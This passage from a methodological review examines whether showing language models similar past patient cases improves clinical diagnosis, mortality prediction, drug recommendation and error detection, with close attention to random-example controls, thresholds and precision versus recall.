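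Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 48.9% when the pool contained the target patient's diagnosis, but fell from 30.0% to 27.6% when it did not. The difference was clearer for the model's top five diagnoses. These included the right one for 62.1% of patients whose diagnosis was in the pool, up from 52.0%, while the share for other patients stayed at about 36.5%. The model may be taking candidate diagnoses from the cases, which would explain this pattern. Cases without the right diagnosis may also draw it towards a wrong one.

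The overall gain of 3.3 points in first-choice accuracy is larger than the gain in either group, which is impossible if all the figures come from the same runs. Variation between runs may therefore be about as large as the effect.

### Cases compared with guidelines and web searches

*MED-COPILOT* reports a test of whether past cases still help a model that already has clinical guidelines, as they should if they supply something that general knowledge lacks. The system draws on a pool of cases as well as 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE, the British body that issues clinical guidance. It links the guidelines in a graph of diseases, drugs and recommendations, so a search can follow connections such as the one between a drug and its contraindications.

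One task used 1,000 intensive care notes from MIMIC-IV. The model read the patient's symptoms, the findings and the doctor's assessment, then wrote a treatment plan. The developers compared it with the doctor's plan using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. They also used two sets of exam questions, MedQA and the clinical part of MMLU. GPT-4.1-mini scored as follows:

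| | Treatment plan, ROUGE-L | MedQA | MMLU-clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.144 | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Similar patients | 0.159 | 85.1% | 91.4% |
| Guidelines | 0.258 | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Both | 0.291 | 91.2% | 97.1% |

Guidelines helped more than similar patients on all three measures. This is surprising for treatment plans, where past cases should help most, though it would be expected on exam questions, which mostly test general knowledge. Adding similar patients to the guidelines still improved all three measures further, so the two sources may complement each other.

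A model can raise its ROUGE-L score without writing a better plan by picking up the hospital's usual phrasing, and a sound plan scores badly if it differs from the doctor's. No clinicians evaluated the system. Its developers also do not report keeping the test notes out of the case pool, half of which came from MIMIC-IV. If the search found a test patient's own record, the model could have copied the real plan. The small gain from similar patients alone, 0.015, suggests that this was not common.

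In Deng and colleagues' experiments, web searches helped DeepSeek-R1 more than past cases did. The researchers blocked sites such as PubMed that might contain the test cases. They also tried retrieving single reasoning steps from the pool of past cases. The program split the written reasoning behind each case into steps, extracted the medical terms, and chose the ten steps whose terms overlapped most with the target patient's. The full program, MultiDx, gets a list of likely diagnoses from each source and from a reorganised version of the patient's own notes. The model then merges the lists and compares the leading candidates.

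| Added to DeepSeek-R1 | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis in top five | Reasoning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 41.9% | 64.8% |
| Similar cases | 39.3% | 48.9% | 63.4% |
| Single reasoning steps | 38.6% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| Web search | 41.6% | 55.3% | 46.0% |
| Full MultiDx | 42.0% | 57.7% | 66.2% |

The full program's first diagnosis was correct only 0.4 points more often than with web search alone. The cases added little here, though they might have accounted for a larger share of the improvement without web search.

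Some of the top-five gains may also come from the prompt. Deng and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, without retrieval. It ranked the right diagnosis first for 28.4% of patients and in its top ten for only 29.5%, so it probably rarely listed many alternatives. The MultiDx prompts ask for a list, which gives a model more chances to include the right diagnosis, whatever the cases contain.

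### Whether the reasoning improves

A model can answer correctly without reasoning well about the patient, for instance by copying a similar patient's diagnosis that happens to fit. Most of these studies score only the answer. Deng and colleagues also measured reasoning recall, the share of the key steps in the reference reasoning that appear in the model's explanation.

Similar cases improved the diagnoses but slightly lowered reasoning recall, from 64.8% to 63.4%. Single reasoning steps lowered it further, to 57.3%, even though recall measures such steps. The model may have taken diagnoses from the retrieved material without working through the evidence, or it may have written shorter explanations. Either would lower recall, so the scores can't be used to tell which happened. Recall also counts only the steps that are present, so including a false step or a finding from another patient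 doesn't lower the score.

The full program scored 66.2%, slightly better than the model alone. The gap was much larger on a second set of 50 hospital notes, where MultiDx scored 66.5% and DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 47.3%. But a method in which the model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer scored 66.2% on the same notes without any retrieved cases.

Lee and colleagues examined the errors that remained when a model had the source report in its prompt. A second language model sorted these errors into types. For four of the leading general models, including GPT-5.2, more than 40% of the errors were answers to a different task from the one in the question. In one case, a patient was bleeding from an artery in the chest wall, and the report's next step was an emergency angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The model recommended an angiogram followed by blocking the artery to stop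 the bleeding. This answer was marked wrong, although many doctors might accept it.

Other errors were more clearly failures to follow the case. A girl had a blocked coronary artery after a heart procedure, and her doctors examined it with an ultrasound probe inside the vessel. The next step in the report was a CT scan. The model recommended the ultrasound again, even though its prompt included the fact that the doctors had done it.

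Ou and colleagues had GPT-4o sort ExpRAG's wrong answers using the question, the options and the model's stated rationale. GPT-4o attributed 47% of them to retrieved text that contained only part of the correct answer, 23% to similar patients whose records lacked the correct points, and 15% to wrong numbers in the retrieved text, such as "2 weeks" instead of "5 days". These categories treat past records as a place to look up the answer, but two weeks may have been the right instruction for the earlier patient. In that case, the record was correct and the model wrongly applied it to someone else. None of the three categories shows whether the model noticed that the patients differed.

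## Similar patients compared with random patients

Ou et al. and Anil et al. both reported better answers with similar cases, but neither team tested random ones. Putting similar patients in a prompt usually also changes the wording of the instruction and adds examples with known outcomes, so the improvement may not come from the similarity of those examples to the target patient. Only a benefit from similarity would support the idea that a model learns from comparable patients as a doctor might.

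Zhan and colleagues designed their cancer experiments to separate the three. They rebuilt the method of Anil and colleagues on MIMIC-IV, using the same embedding model to select cases and nearly the same prompt text, and added the missing controls. Their 11 groups of cancer patients contained 14,164 records, with 2,282 deaths within 90 days of discharge. The death rate ranged from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. They reserved 5,666 records, including 912 deaths, for the final test and drew the example patients from the rest. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

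### Five prompts for each patient

Every test patient's discharge summary went into five different prompts.

| Prompt | Example patients | Outcomes attached to them |
|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | None | None |
| Note alone, matched wording | None | None |
| Random examples | Five with the same cancer, drawn by chance | True |
| Similar examples | The five nearest with the same cancer | True |
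| Shuffled outcomes | The same five nearest | True outcomes, reassigned among the five |

The original wording comes from Anil and colleagues' code for prompts without examples. It is brief and doesn't explain which of the two allowed answers, POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, means death. Their few-shot prompt explains this and lists things to consider, such as symptoms and response to treatment. Comparing the two prompts would therefore attribute any benefit of the clearer instructions to the examples. For the matched wording, Zhan and colleagues took the few-shot prompt and deleted only the two phrases that mention examples.

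The random examples, shown with the same instruction, are the control for similarity. The shuffled prompt tests whether the model learns from the link between each patient's note and outcome. For instance, if the model learned from the examples that the patients with failing livers were the ones who died, attaching the deaths to the wrong notes should make its predictions worse.

### Ranking patients by risk

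The main test compared similar examples with random ones. Before running it, the team decided to call the two equivalent if the plausible range for the difference in AUROC lay entirely between −0.03 and 0.03. A difference of 0.03 means three more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred.

Similar examples scored 0.006 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.006 to 0.018, so the two were equivalent by this rule. Similar examples had the higher AUROC in eight of the 11 cancers, but the only clear difference was in prostate cancer, where they scored 0.036 lower.

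Adding either kind of example made the ranking of patients worse than using the note alone with matched wording. Similar examples lowered AUROC by 0.034 (0.024 to 0.045) and random ones by 0.043 (0.032 to 0.054). Random examples worsened the ranking in every cancer, while similar examples worsened it in ten cancers and made no difference in colorectal cancer.

The team repeated the comparison with summaries in place of full notes, and with Qwen3-32B, a model with four times as many parameters. The average AUROCs were:

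| | Qwen3-8B, full notes | Qwen3-8B, summaries | Qwen3-32B, full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target patient alone | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.871 |
| Random examples | 0.809 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| Similar examples | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.848 |

These averages count every cancer equally. The differences in the text give more weight to cancers with more precise results, so they don't exactly match the differences between the averages in the table.

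The examples lowered performance less in the larger model, Qwen3-32B, but it still did best without them. Random examples scored slightly higher than similar ones, by 0.009 (0.001 to 0.017). Zhan and colleagues do not take this as evidence that similarity is harmful, because the small difference was in the opposite direction for Qwen3-8B. With summaries, similar examples scored only 0.007 below the target's summary alone, with an interval that just reached zero.

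Cases chosen by the team's larger embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, beat random ones by 0.021 (0.010 to 0.033). Similarity therefore helped here, and the finding that similar and random cases were equivalent applies only to the original search model. But the prompt with these cases still scored 0.019 below the note alone, so the better search recovered about half of the performance lost by adding examples.

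The wording mattered about as much as the examples. Without examples, average AUROC was 0.828 with the original wording and 0.858 with the matched wording, so a study that compared a few-shot prompt with the original zero-shot prompt would be using the weaker baseline. The examples did not help in these data even against that baseline, since the prompts that included them averaged 0.809 and 0.818.

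Shuffling the outcomes did not detectably lower the model's score. The model scored 0.006 lower with the true outcomes than with the shuffled ones, with an interval from 0.015 lower to 0.003 higher. The test was weak because for 48% of the records all five similar patients had the same outcome, almost always survival, so shuffling left the prompt unchanged. Still, it gave no sign that the model had learned which kinds of patient die.

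The team also trained simple statistical classifiers on the same labelled patients that supplied the examples. A classifier that used the stronger embeddings had an average AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.818 when the prompt included similar examples. Giving the model only the note worked about as well as that classifier and required no labelled patients. A hospital with several hundred labelled records could make better predictions by training a small classifier on them than by putting five at a time in a prompt.

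### Higher accuracy from fewer predicted deaths

Accuracy suggested the opposite. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of death in every row except the one with a fitted threshold.

| | Accuracy | Predicted to die | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note alone, original wording | 46.9% | 69% | 0.504 |
| Note alone, matched wording | 75.1% | 36% | 0.227 |
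| Random examples | 82.7% | 18% | 0.145 |
| Similar examples | 82.8% | 18% | 0.144 |
| Note alone, matched wording, fitted threshold | 86.5% | 9% | – |
| Survival for everyone | 83.6% | 0% | – |

Similar examples raised accuracy by almost eight points over the matched wording and 36 over the original. This is the benefit that Anil and colleagues reported. Random examples raised it by practically the same amount, so the gain did not depend on similarity. Predicted deaths also fell from more than twice the true rate to close to it, which removed many false alarms, but the ranking got worse.

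If the examples only made the model more reluctant to predict death, raising the threshold should have the same effect. Zhan and colleagues chose one threshold per cancer, using the note-alone scores of a separate group of patients, and applied it to the test patients. Accuracy rose to 86.5% and was higher than with similar or random examples in all 11 cancers. Like showing examples, fitting a threshold requires patients with known outcomes. The team also tried a rule that needs no outcomes, predicting death for anyone whose score was above the average for their cancer. Its accuracy was only 74.7%, and it still predicted death for 36% of patients.

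The fitted threshold is a useful comparison but a poor way to make decisions. It predicted death for only 9% of patients when 16% died, so it must have missed at least four in ten of the deaths. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy among patients who died and the accuracy among those who survived. The fitted threshold had the highest accuracy in the table, but its balanced accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.69 with similar examples and 0.75 for the note alone at the ordinary threshold.

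Predicting that every patient would survive was also more accurate on average than using either kind of example. Similar examples did better than that rule in three cancers, and random examples did better than it in four.

The Brier score improved for much the same reason, falling from 0.227 to 0.144 with similar examples. The raw scores were closer to what happened, which has some value if someone wants to use them. But giving every patient the death rate for their cancer would do better still, with a Brier score of about 0.13.

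### How the outcomes shown change the answer

The search found patients who resembled the target, and their outcomes helped predict the target's. Zhan and colleagues used the share of deaths among the five similar patients as a risk score, without the language model. This "neighbour vote" had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.52 for five random patients. The model did much better using the target's own note alone, with an AUROC of 0.86.

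The team then measured how much each source contributed to the answer when the prompt contained examples. They used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others:

$$z_{\text{examples}} = \beta_{\text{note}}\,z_{\text{note}} + \beta_{\text{deaths}}\,d + \text{error}$$

Here $z_{\text{examples}}$ is the model's log-odds of death with the examples, $z_{\text{note}}$ is its log-odds of death from the note alone, and $d$ is the number of deaths among the five patients shown. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the death answer to that of the survival answer. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the average for that cancer.

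With similar examples, the target's note had a weight of 0.55 and the death count a weight of 0.43. The weights would be 1 and 0 if the examples did not change how the model read the note. For a woman whose note alone puts her one standard deviation above the average risk for her cancer, the regression predicts a score 0.55 standard deviations above average if her five examples include an average number of deaths. The prediction rises to 0.98 if the number of deaths is one standard deviation above average and falls to 0.12 if it is one below.

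The number of deaths among similar patients is partly a legitimate clue to the target patient's risk, since people with a poor outlook tend to resemble others with a poor outlook. The number among randomly chosen patients has nothing to do with the target patient, but it still had a weight of 0.17. A patient whose random examples happened to include more deaths got a higher risk score for no medical reason.

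*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) describes a related effect outside medicine. The researchers had one language model judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were correct. They kept those answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples shown to the judge. On one dataset, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55% to 58% when one or two of the examples were marked "Yes", but 86% when three were. Most of the extra acceptances were mistakes. The set with three "Yes" examples also had a different mix of question types, so the labels may not explain the whole jump.

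Ahmad and colleagues found an effect in only one direction, since a majority of "No" examples did not make the judge stricter. In the cancer experiments, however, examples that were mostly survivors made death predictions less frequent. How closely a model follows the balance of its examples probably depends on the model, the task and which answer it already favours.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the examples add the number of deaths among them as a new input and reduce the influence of the patient's own note. That number is informative only when the example patients are similar rather than random, and even then it is less informative than the note it partly displaces.

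However, a weak clue need not make predictions worse. In another experiment, the team combined the note-alone score with the score of a word-counting classifier, using weights fitted to known outcomes. The combination had an AUROC of 0.866, slightly above the 0.858 for the note alone, although the classifier alone had only 0.814. If displacement explains the loss, the model is giving the death count too much weight. The prompt contains no information about how reliable the past outcomes are as a guide.

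The result of an extra control does not fully fit this explanation. The team chose random examples for each target that included exactly as many deaths as its similar examples. These random patients gave a higher AUROC than the similar ones in all 11 cancers, by 0.019 overall (0.003 to 0.034). The death count was the same, so the similar notes themselves must have lowered the AUROC somewhat. The model gave the target's note more weight with the random patients, but only slightly (0.59 against 0.56). The team ran this control only on the development set, the 3,682 records they used while designing the study, so it needs repeating.

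### What remains in the model's internal state

The examples might have made the model lose information about the target patient, or the model might have kept that information without using it in its answer. To investigate, the team used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an outcome from a model's internal numbers.

As a language model processes a prompt, it builds up a long list of numbers called a hidden state. At the end of the prompt, it multiplies the final hidden state $h$ by fixed weights to get a score for each possible next word. Its preference for the death answer over the survival answer is therefore roughly a weighted sum:

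$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{P(\text{survival})}\approx u\cdot h$$

The weights $u$ come from the model's general training, and nobody fitted them to cancer outcomes. The probe uses the same hidden state but replaces $u$ with weights learned from 4,470 records with known outcomes. On the development set, the average AUROCs were:

| | Note alone | With five similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 0.846 | 0.795 |
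| Probe | 0.860 | 0.845 |

Adding examples lowered the AUROC of the model's answer by 0.051 but the probe's by only 0.015. Most of the information needed to rank the patients was still in the hidden state, but the model no longer used it well to produce its answer. For the table, the team trained and tested each probe on hidden states from the same kind of prompt. When they applied the note-alone probe to hidden states from prompts with examples, its AUROC fell to 0.755, which suggests that the examples changed how the model represents risk.

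This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the hidden state after five examples also contains information about those patients and their outcomes. The probe can use that information, so its score of 0.845 doesn't come only from the target's note. The probe also needed about 500 labelled records to match the model's own note-alone answer. On the final test set, after training on 8,126 records, its AUROC was only 0.011 higher than that of the note-alone answer.

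### Longer prompts and other explanations

Five full notes also make the prompt about six times longer, and length alone can reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that five models' performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information.

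The results with summaries fit both explanations. Summaries cut the few-shot prompt from about 16,000 tokens to about 2,500, and the loss from similar examples shrank from 0.034 to 0.007. The shortened prompt was about as long as one containing only the target patient's full note, but its average AUROC was still lower (0.847 against 0.858), so length can't be the only problem. Length also can't explain why the answer followed the number of deaths among random patients, since changing "POSITIVE" to "NEGATIVE" adds almost no text. Zhan and colleagues did not run the cleanest test, which would be to lengthen the note-alone prompt with text that contains no outcomes.

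Another limit is that the model could not reason in writing before answering. The team turned off Qwen3's thinking mode and began the model's reply with "The correct answer is". A model that first wrote out how the target differed from each example might weigh the examples more sensibly.

But reasoning does not guarantee this. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that worked examples significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models. The paper suggests that following the style and format of the examples distracts these models from the problem. In Deng and colleagues' study, though, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made slightly more correct diagnoses with similar cases. Nobody has repeated the cancer experiments with thinking turned on or with one of the leading commercial models.

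The target notes were also unusually informative for this task. A discharge summary may already state the prognosis and describe plans for end-of-life care, so another patient's record can add little. Another patient's record could add more to an admission note. All the patients came from one hospital, both language models belonged to the same family, and the team never varied the number of examples.

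The team set the 0.03 margin after seeing development results for three cancers, which could look like choosing a margin to suit the results. The choice made little difference, because the final interval would also have fitted within a margin of 0.02. They also formed the explanation about displaced evidence after looking at the development data. The regression gave nearly the same weights on the test set, which supports the explanation, but the team did not repeat on that set the comparison of hidden states with and without examples.

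### Other comparisons with random examples

A smaller clinical study also found no consistent advantage for similar cases over random ones. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (Chai and Zomorrodi, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from a medical manual, using multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, tests and treatment. The prompts contained either similar or random cases, along with written reasoning, and the program shuffled the answer options over several attempts.

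Similar cases did not consistently improve scores more than random ones. With similar cases, GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. The added reasoning and shuffling could have caused either change. The comparison between similar and random cases was also weak because the examples came from only about 11 cases (30% of the 36), so the "most similar" one may not be very similar.

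Similarity clearly mattered in a different kind of task. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) describes a model that filled in fields such as the number of infarcts (areas of dead tissue) from a radiologist's report. Random examples did not significantly improve on having none, but similar ones beat random ones. For the number of infarcts, accuracy rose from 66% without examples to 81% with similar ones. The answer in this task is already in the target patient's report, whereas an earlier patient's death can't settle a prognosis. An example can show the model how to record a particular kind of finding, and similar reports are more likely to contain that kind.

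The best evidence that similar patients can improve predictions comes from a model trained to use them. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which makes 1,443 yes-or-no predictions about emergency patients in MIMIC-IV, including diagnoses, admission to intensive care and death. For each patient, PRISM finds the three past patients with the most similar records and the three with the most similar heart tracings (ECGs). It averages the embeddings within each group and gives its language model the two averages, without the past patients' notes or outcomes.

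PRISM's AUROC was 0.9092 with similar patients, 0.8995 with random ones and 0.8993 with none. Similar patients added about 0.01, and random ones did no harm, unlike in the cancer experiments. It may have helped that the model could learn during training how much weight to give the extra input, and that it had no death count to follow.

The gain was also uneven. Similar patients gave better results than random ones on 701 tasks and worse results on 633, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.067). In a test on patients from a different period, the advantage was only 0.0005. After further training on patients from Stanford, it was 0.033, but that figure is harder to interpret because Shafiq and colleagues substituted random patients only at test time, in a model that had learned to rely on similar ones. Some loss was to be expected from the substitution, and a model trained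 without similar patients might have done better than this control.

### When past cases may still help

Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Anil and colleagues, whose patients, outcomes and models were different. They suggest four conditions under which examples may improve predictions:

- Without examples, the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Examples can then correct the imbalance, though this may raise only accuracy.
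- The outcome depends on a cut-off specific to the group. General medical knowledge may indicate which glioma patients have a better outlook, but not which of them will live past 14 months, the cut-off that Anil and colleagues used. Past patients can show where that line falls.
- The examples are short, have the same structure and include the facts that most affect prognosis.
- The patients are otherwise alike and both outcomes are common, so the five examples usually include both and are about as informative as the target's own note.

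The glioma study met most of these conditions. About 39% of its patients lived past the cut-off. The smaller Llama model was right for 65.7% of patients from the full notes, and predicting the majority outcome among the similar patients was right for 65%. Moving towards the similar patients' outcomes could therefore reduce a model's accuracy much less there than in the cancer experiments, where the note was far more informative.

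Two other studies fit the idea that examples help most when the model does poorly without them. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), worked examples with written explanations raised models' average AUROC from 0.552, barely above guessing, to 0.648. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested how well models predict outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission, using MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital. Adding examples raised AUROC by 0.077 for a Gemini model, 0.072 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.059 for a large Qwen3 model, but no prompting method helped every model on every task. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, so a shift in the threshold can't explain these gains. They also show that the loss Zhan and colleagues found is not a general effect of adding examples.

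The conditions remain hypotheses. The threshold and summary experiments partly address the first and third, but the others can't be tested with Zhan and colleagues' data. One way to start testing them would be to predict death within a year for the same patients, because the outcomes would be more balanced and the discharge summary would contain less information about them.

### Four checks for future studies

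Zhan and colleagues recommend four checks for any study that shows a model similar patients:

1. Run the same prompt with the same number of random patients.
2. Compare it with a prompt without examples that otherwise has the same wording.
3. Report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, together with accuracy, the share of patients the model flags, and the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer.
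4. Fit a threshold to the scores from the prompt without examples, using separate patients with known outcomes, and see whether that produces the same gain.

The first three need no additional patients, so a team that has already run a few-shot experiment could add them for little more than the cost of computing.

The team's own results suggest that the list is incomplete. Similar patients differ from random ones in how many had bad outcomes, so the random examples used as a control should also match the similar ones on that number. A prompt of equal length without outcomes would help separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the extra text.

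Results also depend on which random examples are drawn. When Ahmad and colleagues tested five different worked examples, one per prompt, accuracy on one dataset ranged from 53% to 71%. Zhan and colleagues drew new random patients for every target, so lucky and unlucky draws largely averaged out over 5,666 records. A study that puts the same few random patients in every prompt would need to repeat the experiment with several sets.

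## Whether retrieved cases raise sensitivity or only the number of positive answers

In the cancer experiments, example patients made the model predict fewer deaths, but in other tasks retrieved cases often make it recommend more drugs or flag more messages. Its sensitivity then rises, either because it better distinguishes true problems from false ones or because it gives positive answers more often.

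Suppose, to invent an example, that 20 of 100 patients have a problem. Without cases, the model flags 18 patients and is right about 10 of them. With cases, it catches 15 of the 20, but this could come about in two ways:

| | Without cases | Says yes more often | Tells patients apart better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 18 | 35 | 23 |
| Problems caught, of 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| False alarms, of 80 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
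| Sensitivity | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 56% | 43% | 65% |

Sensitivity is the same in the last two columns, but precision is not. It depends on the false-positive rate, the share of patients without the problem whom the model flags anyway:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}}=\frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

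Precision rises only if sensitivity grows by a larger factor than the false-positive rate. Lowering the decision threshold usually lowers precision, because the patients it adds have lower scores and a smaller share of them have the problem. It does not change AUROC. If the model separates patients better, AUROC should rise, and sensitivity can increase without a loss of precision.

Precision can fall even when a model gets better at separating positives from negatives, if it also gives more positive answers. AUROC would help to show whether separation improved, but the studies below do not report it. Their models produce lists or labels instead of risk scores, so this section relies on precision and false alarms.

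### Drug recommendations

A model that recommends drugs answers yes or no for every drug it could name, and a yes counts as correct if the doctor prescribed that drug. Answering yes to more drugs can raise recall even if the model has learned nothing about the patient.

*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a language model the diagnoses and prescriptions of similar patients. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, applied to the words and short phrases in patients' records. It keeps only cases that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average. This usually leaves fewer than six cases, and the system adds none if no case scores that high.

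On MIMIC-IV data, the program raised F1 from 0.14 to 0.34 for BioGPT, a small biomedical model, and from 0.23 to 0.54 for BioMistral, a larger one. Liu and colleagues did not report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell whether the lists became more accurate or only longer. Part of the gain may also come from the format. The models had to name drug categories from a standard classification, and the cases contain valid categories. The share of BioGPT's terms that were not in the classification fell from 84% without cases to 40% with them.

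Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, did report both measures. They wrote their own version of TreatRAG and tested it on notes on Parkinson's disease patients at a Korean hospital. The hospital supplied data on 947 patients, but only 330 had the visit records the team needed. Of these, 266 formed the case pool and 64 the test set, with 767 visits. For each visit, the model read the note with the treatment plan removed, plus up to three earlier notes, and had to list the drugs the doctor prescribed.

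With TreatRAG, Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 60.9% to 86.2%, while its precision stayed at about 47%. Qwen3-8B's recall rose from 75.5% to 84.7%, but its precision fell from 81.0% to 72.4%, and its F1 was slightly lower than without cases.

Dividing recall by precision gives a rough count of how many drugs a model listed for each one prescribed. This ratio rose from about 1.3 to 1.8 for Llama and from 0.9 to 1.2 for Qwen, so both lists grew by more than a quarter. A little under half of Llama's additional drugs were correct, as were about two in five of Qwen's. Drugs picked at random from the two dozen in the test set would almost certainly have been correct much less often, so the cases helped the models choose plausible treatments. But a list of the clinic's most common Parkinson's drugs might have helped as much. Huh and colleagues did not test the models with cases from randomly chosen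 patients in the pool, which would have shown how much similarity contributed.

### Majority bias and an attempt to prevent it

Huh and colleagues attribute TreatRAG's errors to majority bias, in which a model repeats the most common answer among the retrieved cases whether or not it fits the target patient. For instance, if five of seven similar patients take amantadine, the model may recommend it for a patient with hallucinations, which amantadine can make worse. This bias raises recall for common drugs, because most patients do take them, and lowers precision for unusual patients.

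Their evidence for this is indirect. They counted the different drugs in the retrieved cases and found that the target patient's doctor had prescribed 49.3% of them with one case and 33.2% with seven. That shows how much irrelevant material the model had to ignore, but some decline was likely with any search method, since each additional case can bring in new drugs. It also doesn't show that the model favoured the most common drugs. A direct test would change how many of the retrieved patients take a drug, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's recommendation changes too.

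PACE-RAG, their alternative, begins with a draft prescription that the model writes from the target patient's notes alone. The program then revises the draft:

1. The model picks out at most two new or worsening symptoms, in the exact words of the note. If the patient is stable, it picks none and the program does not search. Otherwise, the program retrieves up to seven cases for each symptom, all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.
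2. For each symptom, the model lists the drugs that doctors newly prescribed for it in those cases. It has to ignore drugs that the patients were already taking, and leaves the list empty if the cases do not show a drug being added for that symptom.
3. The model checks the draft. It keeps every drug that the target patient already takes, and accepts a new one only if it is on the list from the second step.
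4. It writes a summary of the reasons for the doctor.

The paper describes the third step as keeping, adding or removing drugs, with removal if the notes document a side effect or another reason to stop. But the published prompt forbids the model to drop any current drug, and "remove" applies only to new drugs in the draft. PACE-RAG could therefore keep the patient who has hallucinations on amantadine if she was already taking it.

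The next table gives recall, then precision, both in percent. In the MIMIC-IV test, the models had to name the drug classes given during 1,094 hospital admissions, based on the diagnoses and earlier stays.

| | Parkinson's, Llama | Parkinson's, Qwen | MIMIC-IV, Llama | MIMIC-IV, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60.9 / 47.0 | 75.5 / 81.0 | 17.6 / 49.6 | 29.1 / 47.5 |
| Guidelines | 65.6 / 45.3 | 68.3 / 78.3 | 20.4 / 46.7 | 22.6 / 40.0 |
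| TreatRAG | 86.2 / 46.8 | 84.7 / 72.4 | 26.1 / 65.5 | 36.4 / 54.8 |
| PACE-RAG | 80.4 / 76.7 | 81.9 / 83.8 | 34.6 / 49.2 | 45.9 / 57.0 |

For the Parkinson's patients, PACE-RAG had slightly lower recall than TreatRAG but much higher precision. Both measures were higher with PACE-RAG than without retrieval, so the model was choosing drugs more accurately, not only listing more of them.

The retrieved cases may not explain all of PACE-RAG's performance, because people with Parkinson's disease often stay on the same drugs from one visit to the next, and the program copies current drugs automatically. Huh and colleagues do not report how well a program would do by repeating the last prescription, so the size of this effect is unknown. When they replaced the cases with guidelines, F1 fell from 0.810 to 0.694, which suggests that the cases were a better source of new drugs than the guidelines.

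Two Parkinson's specialists also compared PACE-RAG's explanations with those of the guideline method for ten cases. They preferred PACE-RAG's or rated the two equal 70% of the time. They did not compare PACE-RAG with TreatRAG, so their ratings are not evidence about majority bias.

The argument fits the MIMIC-IV results less well, because TreatRAG raised recall and precision in both models. With TreatRAG, Llama listed only slightly more drug classes than without retrieval (about 0.40 for each class prescribed, up from 0.35), but a much larger share of them were correct. PACE-RAG raised the ratio to about 0.70, and precision fell back to its level without retrieval. PACE-RAG's F1 was 36.9%, only slightly higher than TreatRAG's 35.3%.

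Following the majority may be a good strategy for hospital patients, because many of them get the same routine drugs, such as laxatives and heparin to prevent blood clots. Huh and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since their MIMIC-IV prompt makes an exception for routine drugs that "consistently accompany the diagnosis across many similar cases". The Parkinson's prompt has no such exception. Majority bias does much more harm when patients who look similar need different drugs than when nearly everyone gets the same ones.

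### Finding errors in notes

When a model checks medical notes for mistakes, a positive answer means that the note contains an error. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested nine models on MEDEC, a public set of medical texts. Each text is either correct or contains one error that clinically trained annotators inserted. In one example, they changed the diagnosis from hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (a thickening of the heart muscle), which the examination supported, to aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

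The models received no examples, ten random ones, or the ten closest by cosine similarity, so this study has the random-example control that the drug studies lack. Each example was a text from the training set with either its error and the correction or a label marking it as correct. All the examples come from scenarios in the style of medical board exams, not from real patient records, although about a third of the 925 test texts are real hospital notes.

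According to the paper's summary, similar examples reduced the false-positive rate by "about 15%". That is a relative reduction. The published rates are for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and fell from 24.4% with random examples to 21.1% with similar ones. This is a drop of 3.3 percentage points, or 13.6% of the earlier rate. Combining these rates with the published accuracy and recall figures gives approximate counts:

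| GPT-4.1 | Errors flagged, of 475 | False alarms, of 450 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 305 | 125 | 71% |
| Ten random examples | 320 | 110 | 74% |
| Ten similar examples | 319 | 95 | 77% |

Random examples helped the model catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms. The total number of flags stayed at about 430, so the improvement can't come from flagging more notes. With similar examples instead of random ones, the model raised 15 fewer false alarms but missed about one more error. Similarity therefore improved precision, but not sensitivity, in judging whether a note contains an error.

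The summary also states that random examples raised the false-positive rate, but in the published figures the rate fell from 27.7% to 24.4%. Those figures cover only GPT-4.1, so other models may have behaved differently.

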